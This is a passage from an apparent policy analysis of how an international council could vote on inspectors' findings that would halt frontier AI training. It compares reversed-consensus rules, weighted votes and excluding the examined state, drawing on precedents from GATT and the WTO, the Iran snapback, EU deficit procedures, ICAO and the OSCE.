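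Penrose's result also requires citizens' votes to be uncorrelated, as *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* notes. An alarming inspection report would probably shift opinion across a whole country at once, and governments would normally vote on a finding without asking their citizens. Square-root weights are still a possible compromise between equal votes for states and votes proportional to population, but the mathematical case for them is weaker here.

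### The objection from less powerful states

Developing countries began to oppose weighted voting in international bodies in the 1960s and 1970s. They still complain that the IMF gives them too little say over the conditions attached to its loans. The Group of 24, which represents developing countries on monetary matters, has called their underrepresentation a threat to the Fund's "legitimacy and credibility", according to Boston University. The complaint would be stronger against an AI council with weighted votes, because a country can avoid the IMF's conditions by not borrowing but cannot avoid the danger from a system that another country trains.

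Supporters reply, like defenders of the veto, that powerful states may otherwise stay away. Their usual example is the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining. Forethought writes that the United States refused to join in 1994 because other members rejected weighted voting, but the history is less clear. President Reagan rejected the original 1982 treaty partly because he thought the United States would have too little influence over decisions. President Clinton's government signed the revised agreement in 1994, but the Senate never approved it. Opponents there also disliked paying royalties to an international body.

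The 1994 revision protected powerful states without weighting any votes. The Authority's 36-member council has groups, called chambers, for major consumers of the minerals, major investors in seabed mining and major exporters, with four seats each. The remaining 24 seats go mainly to developing states. If members cannot reach consensus, most important decisions need two thirds of the whole council and fail if a majority of any chamber opposes them. Large investors therefore need three votes to block a decision through their chamber. The American president accepted this arrangement but the Senate did not, so the case gives only limited support to the claim that powerful states insist on weighted votes.

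Weights could also give less powerful states more protection than they have at the IMF, where only about 5% of votes are divided equally among members. The World Bank's investment insurance agency gives developed and developing countries equal vote totals. If the model council did the same, A might have 30 votes, B 20 and the other 13 members 50 in total. With a 60% quota, neither A nor B could block a finding alone. The two could not pass one without support from the other 13, who would also need A or B. A finding against A would pass if B and 11 others supported it. This arrangement comes closest to what supporters of weighting promise, but A would have to give up the veto it would have with 45 votes and a 70% quota.

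## The case for findings that stand unless members reject them

Under all the voting arrangements described so far, training continues if the council fails to agree. A state can therefore avoid a halt by keeping the yes votes below the required number, without showing that its system is safe. Reversed rules make a halt the default: an inspectorate proposes a finding, which stands unless the members reject it by a set date.

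The main argument for these rules is that they take the veto away from the state with the most to lose, while still letting members correct an absurd finding. Suppose the inspectors had tested the wrong model. Under reverse consensus, all 15 council members would have to agree to reject the finding, including any government that wanted a halt for its own reasons. Under a reversed two-thirds rule, ten members could reject it even if the other five objected. A and B would need the votes of eight of the other 13 members to reject a finding.

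Reversed rules also help governments that are afraid of offending A. Many non-frontier members may depend on A for trade, weapons or access to AI models. If a finding needs ten yes votes, a government that abstains to avoid trouble makes the finding less likely to pass. If rejecting a finding takes ten votes, abstaining makes it more likely to stand, and the government can truthfully tell A that it did not vote for a halt.

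None of the AI proposals described in earlier sections uses a reversed rule for findings. The closest is the emergency power in the two MIRI drafts, which makes tighter limits the default for 30 days, after which the old limits become the default again. The evidence on reversed rules therefore comes from trade, sanctions and budgets.

### The defendant's veto under GATT

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) governed most world trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. If one member accused another of breaking the rules, a panel of neutral experts, usually trade diplomats, could issue a ruling, which had no legal force until the members adopted it. But every step needed a consensus that included the defendant, so the defendant could block the creation of the panel, the adoption of the ruling, and any trade sanctions for ignoring it.

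According to Lamp (2025), in *Arrested norm development*, the European Economic Community admitted in 1988 that the veto made a defendant "both judge and jury in its own case", but also saw a good reason for it. Panels interpreted the treaty while settling disputes, so a government that could not block a ruling might end up with obligations it had never accepted. A could make the same objection to an AI inspectorate, because inspectors who decide how much help a model must give a would-be weapon maker before it crosses the threshold are partly setting the threshold themselves.

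GATT nevertheless worked fairly well. Davey (1987), in *Dispute Settlement in Gatt*, found that members had no absolute right to a panel but almost always got one if they persisted, sometimes after a long delay. Hudec (1999), in *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*, counted about 115 disputes in the 1980s. At the end of the decade, members were still resolving more than 80% of cases. Hudec, who had sat on several trade panels, thought defendants cooperated because governments, including the two largest powers, the United States and the European Community, wanted a working legal system. Governments felt pressure to comply even with rulings they had vetoed.

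The record then got worse. By the end of 1990, negotiators had agreed to abolish the veto, but the new procedure did not start until 1995. In Hudec's provisional data for the years in between, members failed to adopt 12 of the last 29 rulings, including six of the last nine. He called these "free" vetoes. Blocking a ruling would normally damage a system that the government might later want to use against others, but this no longer mattered once a replacement was on the way.

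If Hudec is right, the 80% figure is weak support for a veto on an AI council. GATT's members held back from vetoing because they expected to be complainants in some cases and defendants in others. Nearly every finding on AI would burden A and B, so those two would have little reason to protect the system by accepting a loss, and they could veto almost any finding without hurting their own interests. A might want to preserve the council for use against B, but a halt that followed a finding against B would stop A's developers too.

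How GATT's members gave up the veto is less encouraging for supporters of reversed rules. In December 1988 they decided to keep it, because they saw little point in forcing rulings on governments not ready to accept them. Less than a year later they changed their minds. Congress had just expanded Section 301, the law under which the United States punishes trading partners on its own judgement, and American officials defended it by complaining that vetoes made GATT too slow and weak. Other governments offered a procedure without vetoes if the United States would stop imposing such penalties outside it.

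Hudec concluded that governments had chosen the lesser of two evils and were no more willing to obey rulings than before. The strongest member had also asked for the change because it expected to bring many cases. On an AI council, the United States or China might accept a rule that findings stand unless members reject them if it feared the other's systems more than it feared a halt. Either country might also accept the rule if the other would otherwise sabotage its data centres whenever the other's intelligence services judged them dangerous.

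### How the WTO adopts a ruling

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* makes consensus the normal rule for the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every member sits. At the main stages of a case, however, the process continues unless the body decides by consensus to stop it.

| Step | GATT in the 1980s | WTO since 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a panel | The defendant can block it. | The panel goes ahead by the second meeting unless all members agree to stop it. |
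| Adopting the panel's ruling | The defendant can block it. | Members adopt it within 60 days unless they all agree to reject it or one side appeals. |
| Hearing an appeal | No appeal exists. | The Appellate Body has 60 days, or 90 at most. |
| Adopting the appeal ruling | No appeal exists. | Members adopt it within 30 days unless they all agree to reject it. |
| Authorising trade sanctions | The defendant can block them. | The complainant gets permission unless all members agree to refuse it. |

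A WTO case begins with talks between the two governments. If these don't settle the dispute within 60 days, the complainant can usually ask for a panel. Brazil did so on 24 November 2026 over extra American duties on its goods, and the United States objected, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Under the earlier GATT system, the United States could have blocked the panel indefinitely by continuing to object. At the WTO, an objection to the first request only delays the panel. If Brazil repeats its request at the next meeting, the panel goes ahead unless the members, including Brazil, reject it by consensus.

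The panel normally has three members, none of them citizens of the countries in the dispute. If the two sides cannot agree on names within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to choose. The panel should report within six months and must not take more than nine. Governments can then study the report and object in writing, but their objections alone do not stop its adoption. Members can reject the ruling only by consensus, which the winner could block by objecting, so adoption is almost automatic. Members have never rejected a ruling this way.

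Hudec found that governments brought about 30 cases a year in the WTO's first 3.3 years, compared with about 16 in GATT's last full years of normal operation. They may have trusted the new procedure more, but the 1994 agreements also gave them many new obligations to complain about. A case with an appeal may take a year from the creation of the panel to adoption, which is too slow for a council that has to act during a training run. An AI council could use the same voting rule with much shorter deadlines, because the rule doesn't cause the delay.

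### How the United States stopped the appeals

The reversed rule applies to rulings but not to appointments to the Appellate Body, which makes the final rulings. The Appellate Body should have seven members, each serving a four-year term, renewable once, and three of them hear each case. According to Steptoe's *Tensions between consensus and voting in WTO decision making*, the prevailing view is that appointing members requires ordinary consensus. A minority argues that filling a vacancy is an "appointment" and not a "decision", so the consensus rule does not apply.

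The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body as members' terms ran out, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear an appeal. A government that loses a case can still file an appeal, and because the Dispute Settlement Body may not adopt the panel's ruling until the appeal is over, the ruling never takes effect. This gives defendants back much of the veto they had under GATT.

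Losing governments have appealed most WTO panel reports "into the void", according to Lester in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*. The United States itself has done so with a ruling on its tax credits, according to SUFE's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*.

American officials say the Appellate Body broke its own rules. The Office of the US Trade Representative complains that the body repeatedly missed the 90-day deadline. The United States also says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and claims to have identified 56 examples between 2000 and 2019.

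Lamp traces the conflict to the end of the veto. Under GATT, a government could reject a panel's interpretation of the treaty by blocking the ruling. At the WTO, it has to propose a different interpretation and persuade three quarters of the members, or in practice all of them. The members have not adopted any official interpretations in 30 years. One former American negotiator said that the United States had wanted this power to be unusable, so that developing countries could not use it to undo the agreements. With no practical way to correct the Appellate Body's interpretations, the United States eventually blocked appointments to the body instead.

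By late 2026, members had made little progress towards ending the blockade. At the November meeting, the WTO reported, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies. The United States again refused the proposal, which was being made for the 102nd time. A ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March had discussed wider reform but reached no meaningful outcome, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). In October, members discussed making panel reports final, which would remove the need for an appeal.

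Some governments have worked around the problem through an interim arrangement, begun in 2020, whose members promise to take appeals to arbitrators instead. It has 61 members and has resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The arrangement cannot help a government that wins a case against the United States, which has not joined.

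The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, denies that the whole system has stopped working. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reports 55 new cases since the appeals stopped. EIN Presswire reported that over one two-year period, members adopted five panel reports without an appeal and settled eight other disputes among themselves. But a defendant now accepts a final ruling only if it chooses to. *A framework for WTO reform*, by the trade lawyer Pauwelyn (2026), says dispute settlement has become voluntary, much as it was under GATT.

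An AI treaty could have the same gap if it suspended the halt until an appeals panel had decided and required consensus to appoint the panel's members. A could block the appointments, then appeal against a finding and keep its developers training indefinitely. To prevent this, the treaty could keep the halt in force during an appeal, make the finding final if the panel could not sit, and let the panel's members stay in office until others replaced them.

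### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council has used a reversed rule to get around the vetoes of great powers. In 2015 it agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran in return for limits on the country's nuclear programme. The United States and its allies wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution. The negotiators therefore wrote the restoration, known as the snapback, into the resolution that approved the deal.

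The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* explains that any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. Such a resolution needed nine votes and could be vetoed by any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back, so Russia and China could no longer use their own vetoes to protect Iran.

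Britain, France and Germany began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, tabled by South Korea as Council president. Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained (Mishra, 2025, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*). A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deal by six months, which failed by the same count (Scoop, 2025, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*). The sanctions returned on 27 September.

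If the Council had instead voted on a resolution to impose the sanctions, the nine members that opposed relief would have been just enough to pass it, but Russia and China could have vetoed it. The result therefore depended on which question the Council voted on, even though each government's position was the same.

Russia and China then denied that the snapback had happened. They argue that the three European countries had lost the right to use it by violating the deal themselves, and that the United States caused the crisis by leaving the deal in 2018. In their view, all the sanctions ended permanently in October 2025, when the 2015 resolution expired. The other side says the sanctions bind every UN member.

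The dispute has left the sanctions with little UN monitoring. A committee of all 15 Council members is supposed to oversee them, with help from a panel of experts. These committees decide by consensus, and this one did not meet in its first year, according to Arab News (*UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). It still had no chair in September 2026. Diplomats told The National that Russia and China had also rejected eight candidates for the panel (*Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026).

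On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) noted that France is considering other ways to monitor the sanctions, including a team of willing states outside the UN, like the one that took over from the experts on North Korea.

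The snapback achieved its immediate purpose, because two permanent members could not stop the sanctions from returning. It did not protect the later steps, which still required either consensus or a resolution that those members could veto. An AI council could face a similar problem if its findings stood unless members rejected them, but renewing the inspectors' mandate required consensus. It could trigger a halt and then lose the inspectors it needed to verify compliance.

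The legal challenge also shows that a state that cannot win the vote can deny that the procedure ever began, because a reversed rule depends on a valid trigger. In this case, the state could cite a long list of grievances about who had broken the deal first. An AI treaty could make such a denial harder to sustain by letting only its inspectorate start the procedure, and by naming a court or arbitrator to settle disputes about whether the inspectorate had done so properly. A could still reject the ruling, but other governments would find it harder to believe that no finding existed.

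### Reversed qualified majorities in the EU

The European Union adopted a reversed qualified majority for some budget penalties in 2011, during the euro crisis, to make them harder to block. Finance ministers had set aside the deficit procedure against France and Germany in 2003.

Under Regulation 1173/2011, if the European Commission recommends a fine for a euro country that has failed to correct an excessive deficit, the fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. The standard amount was 0.2% of the country's GDP, which a qualified majority of ministers could also change.

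The first real test came in July 2016, after ministers decided that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The Commission then had to recommend fines, and it recommended zero, citing the two countries' economic difficulties and promises of reform. The ministers let the recommendation stand. No euro country had paid a fine for an excessive deficit by the time the EU revised its budget rules in 2024.

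The new rule made it harder for ministers to block a penalty, but the Commission did not want to propose one. Governments that could no longer rely on votes in the Council had good reason to put their case to the Commission instead. When a journalist asked in 2016 why the Commission had been lenient with France, Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker answered, "Because it is France." An AI inspectorate could be just as reluctant to issue a finding against A, especially if it depended on A for money, staff or access to models.

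The October 2024 vote on Chinese electric cars shows the rule working when the proposer wants to act. After an investigation into Chinese subsidies, the European Commission proposed duties of up to 35.3% on top of the ordinary 10%. Member governments could block the duties only by a qualified majority.

| Position | States | Share of the EU's population |
|---|---|---|
| For the duties | 10 | 46% |
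| Against the duties | 5 | 23% |
| Abstained | 12 | 31% |

The Commission imposed the duties at the end of the month. Germany, whose carmakers feared Chinese retaliation, voted against them, but too few other states joined it to block them. The duties would have failed if they had needed an ordinary qualified majority, because the ten states that supported them fell well short of the required 15 states and 65% of the population.

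The 12 abstentions decided the result. Several governments did not want to support the duties openly, and under the reversed rule they did not have to. If the model council split in similar proportions, about six members would support a finding, three would oppose it and six would abstain. A rule that required ten yes votes would let training continue, while a reversed two-thirds rule would start the halt. Supporters of reversed rules would welcome the halt, but A could reply that nine of the 15 governments had declined to endorse a decision that shut down its leading developers.

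The car vote is also an easier case than an AI finding, because the duties fell on a country outside the EU. The Commission could collect them at the border without China's cooperation. Germany only had to accept the risk of retaliation, whereas A would have to stop its own companies.

### Who controls the inspectorate

Reversed rules move power from the members to the body that proposes findings. Suppose a panel of five experts proposes findings by majority vote. Under reverse consensus, three experts and one government could impose a halt that the other 14 governments opposed. Under a reversed two-thirds rule, the three experts would need six governments that were unwilling to reject the finding. The experts would also choose which tests to run, when to report and how to word the result.

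A would therefore try to influence the experts before they reported, and above all who was appointed. The WTO has one defence against this for dispute panels: its director-general can name the members when the two sides fail to agree, so a defendant cannot stop a case by rejecting every candidate. No one has that power for the Appellate Body, where a single government has been able to leave every seat empty. *Loophole or Fire Alarm?*, a study of the appointment rule, argues that filling the seats once would not secure the WTO's future, because members could obstruct appointments again.

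An AI treaty could give its own director-general the power to fill vacancies after a deadline, but if appointing the director-general requires consensus, a single member could block that appointment instead. It would be more reliable for members to elect the director-general by a qualified majority, with the current one staying in office until they do. The inspectorate's budget and mandate could likewise continue unchanged unless a qualified majority voted to change them. States that agreed to all this would give up nearly every procedural way to delay a finding, which would make the treaty harder for A and B to sign.

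Protected appointments do not help if the inspectors refuse to act, as the Commission did in 2016. The treaty could require them to propose a finding whenever a test result passed a stated figure, but developers could then more easily train models to stay below it. It could instead let five members demand a formal report, which the inspectors would have to publish with their reasons. That would expose an unjustified refusal without letting a small group of governments impose a halt on their own.

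The members also need a realistic way to overrule the inspectors' reading of the trigger. At the WTO, the lack of one helped turn complaints about particular rulings into an attack on the whole appeals system. Reverse consensus would create a similar problem for an AI council, because one member could preserve an interpretation that the other 14 rejected. A reversed two-thirds rule would let ten members overturn that interpretation while still denying A and B a veto. If governments choose a reversed rule, the two-thirds version is more likely to last.

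## Whether the state under examination should vote

State A could vote on findings against its own systems under all the rules described so far. Courts do not let people judge their own cases, so a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside when someone sues it. On an AI council, A's government would be judging evidence that could lead to the shutdown of its main industry.

The opposing claim is that no decision should bind a state that had no vote in it. Which principle fits better depends on what the council is deciding. If the treaty defines the trigger precisely and members only check a test result against it, they act as a jury, and A has no more right to vote than a defendant has to sit on one. But if members have to interpret a vague trigger or decide how long a halt should last, they are making policy, and governments normally expect a vote on policies that burden them.

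The comparison with courts also has a weakness. The judges who remain after one steps aside are supposed to be neutral, but if A steps aside, its main competitor, B, still votes.

### When exclusion changes the result

If a finding needs a fixed number of yes votes, a no vote from the state under examination has the same effect as its absence. In a 15-member body, excluding that state doesn't change the number of votes needed for a majority or for two thirds. A majority is eight of either 15 or 14 members. Two thirds of 15 is ten, and two thirds of 14 is 9.3, which rounds up to ten.

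| Rule | Support a finding needs if A votes no | Support it needs if A has no vote |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 of the other 14 | 8 of the other 14 |
| Two thirds | 10 of the other 14 | 10 of the other 14 |
| Consensus | It cannot pass. | No objection from the other 14 |
| Nine votes, with vetoes for A and B | It cannot pass. | B and 8 others |
| Weighted votes (A 45, B 25, the rest 30), 70% quota | It cannot pass. | B and 6 others |
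| Reversed two thirds | It stands unless 9 of the other 14 reject it. | It stands unless 10 of the other 14 reject it. |

Excluding the state under examination, A, can change the result under a majority rule if abstentions do not count. Suppose a finding needs two thirds of the votes cast, and six members support it, four oppose it, including A, and five abstain. Support is 60%, so the finding fails. Without A's vote, the split is six to three, exactly two thirds, and the finding passes.

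Excluding A also removes a possible yes vote, since A's government might vote yes if the system frightened its own scientists. If every member votes by coin toss, removing A's vote lowers the council's power to act from 50% to 39.5% under a simple majority, and from 15.1% to 9.0% under the two-thirds rule. Under these two rules, then, excluding A does little for the treaty and gives A a grievance.

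Removing A's vote changes the result far more when A holds a veto. If A loses its vote under the nine-vote rule and B keeps its veto, B is the pivot whenever it joins ninth or later among the remaining 14 members. This raises B's Shapley-Shubik value from about 36.7% to 42.9%. The value for each of the other 13 members more than doubles, from about 2.1% to 4.4%, because a finding no longer needs both frontier states. It still needs the consent of B, A's rival.

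Weighted votes can have a similar effect. Without A's 45 votes, the other members cannot reach 70, so the treaty would have to apply the quota as a share of the remaining votes. B then holds 25 of 55 votes, or 45%, and can block a finding alone, which it could not do when A voted. If B's system is under examination instead, A holds 45 of the remaining 75 votes and could pass a finding by itself under a simple majority.

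The extreme case is a council of two, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, where excluding the state under examination would leave its rival to rule alone.

### The League Covenant and the UN Charter

The League of Nations required unanimity for most decisions, but Article 15 of its Covenant excluded the votes of the parties to a dispute. In October 1931, during Japan's occupation of Manchuria, the League's Council voted 13 to 1 to call on Japan to withdraw its troops. The Council was acting under Article 11, which had no such exception, so Japan's single vote defeated the resolution. China then brought the dispute under Article 15, and in February 1933 the League's Assembly adopted a report against Japan by 42 votes to 1. Japan's vote did not count this time, but Japan still kept its troops in Manchuria.

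Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting in the Security Council, even if it is a permanent member. But the duty applies only to decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, mainly under Chapter VI. It does not cover sanctions or military action under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can still veto enforcement against itself.

Members have rarely obeyed even this limited rule. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) found that only six members had ever abstained because of it, most recently Argentina in June 1960. India and Pakistan, which sat on the Council at different times in the early 1950s, were the only opponents to apply it consistently to each other. Permanent members have had little interest in raising the issue, and the Council has avoided ruling on whether a dispute exists or who is a party to it. In 1946, Britain and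 France abstained over their troops in Syria and Lebanon but denied that the Council had established that a dispute existed.

Security Council members had a clear opportunity to use the rule in March 2014, when Russia vetoed a resolution on the Crimean referendum. The draft fell within Chapter VI because it urged a peaceful settlement, yet no member argued at the meeting that Russia had to abstain (Sievers and Daws, *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*, 2017). Two years later, Ukraine's representative said that members "blatantly ignored" the provision. *The Role of the UN Security Council & General Assembly* (Trahan, 2023) argues that states should invoke it more often, and the law professor Akira Kato has also argued for reviving it (International Law Reporter, *Kato*, 2025).

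An AI treaty could avoid some of these problems by making exclusion automatic. Once the inspectorate's report named the country where the developer trained the system, that country would lose its vote without any ruling from the council. The treaty would have to specify whether the examined state is the company's home country, the host country, or both, since a company from A might train its model in a friendly country's data centres. The exclusion would also have to cover the vote to start the halt. If it applied only to the finding, A could still veto the consequences, much as Article 27(3) allows.

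### The ICAO Council and flight MH17

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, has a stricter rule. Article 84 of its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, bars a member of its 36-seat Council from voting on any dispute to which it is a party. Either side can appeal the Council's decision to the International Court of Justice.

In March 2022, Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the ICAO Council over Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a missile had destroyed over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had failed to uphold its obligations under air law (ICAO, 2025). Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council vote on the Flight MH17 case* reports that the Council had never before decided the merits of a dispute between members. UK Government's *MH17* describes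 the result as a "clear majority".

The case shows that a political council can rule against a nuclear power, but barring parties from voting did not cause the result. Russia had lost its seat in 2022, so it had no vote to give up. Australia did have a seat, so Article 84 barred one of the accusers from voting. Even if Russia had kept its seat and voted no, it could not have blocked the ruling, because the Council decides by a majority of its members and none has a veto.

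Russia had already suspended its participation in the case in the summer of 2024, according to Gwara Media's *Russia was found responsible for downing Malaysia Airlines MH17 flight in 2014*. The Council could reach its decision without Russia's cooperation because it was judging a past event. Australia and the Netherlands next wanted the Council to order Russia to negotiate reparation, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025). Those negotiations would require Russia's cooperation, just as a halt would require A's.

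### Consensus minus one at the OSCE

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia, decides by consensus. In January 1992, as Yugoslavia broke up, its forerunner, the CSCE, adopted an exception called "consensus minus one", which let members act without the consent of the state concerned in cases of "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments. CSCE (1992) limits such action to political declarations and other political steps outside that state's territory, so members could not use the exception to send inspectors in or close anything down.

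Members first used the exception on 12 May 1992, according to Perry's *The OSCE suspension of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (1998). Until the end of June, Yugoslavia could no longer block decisions on the war in Bosnia. In July, members barred it from meetings altogether. The OSCE itself dates the exception's use to the July suspension.

After the May decision, Yugoslavia protested that it was being "deprived of its right to take part" in decisions about crises on its own territory. In the statement attached to Djoric (1992), *Letter dated 13 May 1992*, it conceded that it could not have prevented the declaration under the new rule. It complained that members were turning a forum for dialogue into one for accusation and punishment.

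Perry describes a practical version of the same objection. Some diplomats thought it pointless to criticize Yugoslavia in its absence, and believed that members could influence it only by talking to it. By 1998 the OSCE and Yugoslavia were also deadlocked over monitoring missions to Kosovo and two other regions. The OSCE wanted the missions back before it would consider lifting the suspension, while Yugoslavia offered to readmit them only after the suspension was lifted. Members readmitted Yugoslavia only in 2000, after Slobodan Milošević had lost power, as Security and Human Rights Monitor notes.

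The milder decision of May 1992 is therefore a better model for an AI council than the full suspension. A could lose its vote on one finding but keep its seat, its vote on other matters and its right to answer the inspectors. Its engineers know the most about the system, so the council would want to hear from them. Suspending A could also give it an excuse to expel the inspectors from its laboratories.

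Consensus minus one fails if the accused state has a single ally among the members. Acting against Russia would now need the agreement of at least 56 of the 57 OSCE members, according to an official quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE countries don’t have common opinion on issue of further participation*. Just Security's *When Authoritarians Undermine Multilateral Institutions* points out that Russia can rely on Belarus. Belarus also has its own interest in protecting the rule. Its diplomat Andrei Dapkiunas argues in Belarus.by's *Dapkiunas* that attempts to exclude the two countries misunderstand the organisation's original purpose of overcoming hostility between adversaries.

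Under consensus minus A, any of the other 14 members of the model council could still block a decision against A, and A should have little trouble finding one willing to do so.

### Germany and France in November 2003

Excluding a state from the vote on its own case is less effective when other members expect to be examined next. In 2003, France and Germany both had budget deficits above the EU's limit of 3% of GDP. The European Commission asked finance ministers to declare that neither country had done enough to cut its deficit, and then to give each formal notice to do so, the last step before sanctions.

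The treaty required two thirds of the weighted votes, excluding those of the state concerned. Only countries that used the euro could vote on the notices. The European Court of Justice's *Commission v Council* (2004) records that the ministers followed these rules and the proposals did not get enough votes. The ministers then adopted softer conclusions that set later deadlines and suspended the procedure.

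The Council of the European Union's *2546. samling i Rådet* (2003), the official press release, names the countries that supported each proposal. Applying the voting weights of the time gives these totals:

| Proposal on France | Votes available | Votes needed | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare that France had not taken effective action | 77 | 52 | 37 |
| Give France notice | 60 | 40 | 30 |
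| Adopt the softer conclusions | 60 | 40 | 40 |

Germany's ten votes would have brought support for the notice to France to exactly 40, enough to pass it, and the softer conclusions would have failed without them. The totals in Germany's own case were identical, with France casting the ten decisive votes. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each blocked the notice to the other and helped pass the softer conclusions.

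*The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* (Dutzler and Hable, 2005) blames the failure on "mutual backing of the accused and prospective deficit delinquents". An American diplomatic cable, published by Scoop as *The EU Stability and Growth Pact*, supports part of this. A Commission official had assumed that German ministers would back France for political reasons, despite their private irritation with it. The cable attributes the Italian finance minister's change of sides to self-interest, because Italy might be in Germany's position a year later.

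A trade may not fully explain the votes, however. German officials believed they had made the cuts the ministers asked for, and the Commission had agreed in May that Germany's measures were adequate. Growth had since fallen well below the forecasts. The Commission itself wanted to give both countries another year, so the main dispute was over whether to put them one step away from sanctions. Belgium and Greece supported the notices and, when those failed, the softer conclusions. Some of the smaller countries that opposed the Commission admitted they might have set a dangerous precedent, according to RFE/RL (2003).

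The Court annulled the key parts of the softer conclusions in 2004. But, as Dutzler and Hable explain, it held that the failed votes had produced no decision for it to review. When training continues by default, members of an AI council could protect A in the same way, by withholding their votes so that a court has no decision to overturn. Under the reversed rule that the EU later adopted for fines, withholding votes was no longer enough to protect a state.

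### Hungary and Poland under Article 7

Article 7 of the EU Treaty allows governments to suspend the voting rights of a member that seriously violates the Union's values, and the state concerned has no vote at any stage. Four fifths of the other governments can first declare a clear risk of a serious breach. Sanctions require all of them to agree that the breach exists, after which a qualified majority can suspend rights.

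The Commission started the procedure against Poland in December 2017, mainly over the independence of its courts, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. The two governments promised to protect each other, so neither expected to face sanctions. Some lawyers proposed examining both countries together so that neither could vote in the other's case, but others doubted that the treaty allowed this, because it refers to excluding one state.

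The pact between the two countries explains why sanctions were out of reach, but not why governments never took the first step against Hungary. That step needed the support of 21 of the other 26 governments, so Poland could not have blocked it alone. The governments held hearings but took no decisive action because too few of them supported it, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks*. Some that did not fear becoming the next target may still have disliked the precedent or wanted Hungary's cooperation on other matters.

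A separate budget procedure had more effect. In December 2022, EU governments used it to freeze about €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds by an ordinary qualified majority. Hungary kept its vote, but neither it nor one ally could block the decision. For an AI council, this suggests that denying A's allies a veto matters more than taking away A's vote.

Elections brought about the changes that Article 7 had not. The Commission closed the Polish case in 2024, after voters replaced the government. Hungary has had a new prime minister, Péter Magyar, since May 2026. *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary* (Genovese, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is on course to end its case against Hungary too, with a decision expected in early 2027.

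### Whether A and B would shield each other

A and B have the same reason to protect each other that France and Germany had, but they are also rivals. If a finding stops only the examined state's developers, B would gain from a finding against A, because it could catch up while A's data centres stood idle.

Suppose this chance is worth 30 units to B, and B would lose 100 units if its own developers were halted, as in the earlier example. If B expects A to repay its vote, B does better by shielding A only when there is more than a 30% chance that A's vote will later save B from a finding. If B also fears a dangerous system in A, that would raise the percentage.

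The voting rule strongly affects that chance. Under a two-thirds rule, A has one vote among 15 and would seldom decide B's case, so A's promise to protect B is worth little. If A could veto findings against B, it could block every one, and the promise would be worth much more. Vetoes would therefore encourage A and B to protect each other even if neither could vote on its own systems.

Timing also affects whether states can trade votes. In 2003 the ministers voted on France and Germany on the same day, so each could see at once whether the other kept its side of the bargain. On an AI council, years might pass between a finding against A and one against B. If B helped A, it would have to trust a later American or Chinese government to return the favour. By then, one of them might also have fallen so far behind that it had nothing left to protect.

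Where rivalry prevails, states could use findings against each other. B's intelligence services might give the inspectors selected evidence, and B would then vote on the resulting report. The League Covenant and the Chicago Convention address this by excluding both the accuser and the accused from the vote. An AI treaty could also exclude any state that requested an inspection or provided the main evidence. If A and B were both excluded under the nine-vote rule, neither could veto a finding, and it would need the votes of nine of the other 13 members. B could get around this by asking a friendly state to make the complaint.

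The other 13 members might also join in protecting one another as the technology spread. A government that planned to host a frontier developer would want findings to be hard to reach, as Italy did when it saw its deficit rising. This group is small with only two frontier states, but with five or six it could form a blocking minority under a two-thirds rule.

### When a finding halts every state

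The model council's halt would also stop B's developers, so B could not use a finding to overtake A. B might still want a short halt if it was behind, as the veto-player example showed.

However, A and B can now protect each other more easily because they no longer need to strike a bargain. B can shield A by protecting its own industry. If only A loses its vote, B still judges a case in which it has almost as much at stake. The principle that no one judges their own case, if applied consistently, would exclude both from voting.

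The remaining 13 members could then make a finding with seven votes under a simple majority or nine under a two-thirds rule. If A and B stayed and voted no, a finding would need eight or ten votes, one more in each case. Under a veto rule, their no votes would block a finding altogether, so excluding both states would make one possible.

A and B would have a strong objection. As the earlier example showed, the 13 states that decided might support halts that cost more than they were worth. Those states also have an interest in the result, because a dangerous system threatens them too. If having an interest disqualified a member, nobody could vote. Excluding only the frontier states would treat the loss of an industry as a source of bias, but not exposure to the danger.

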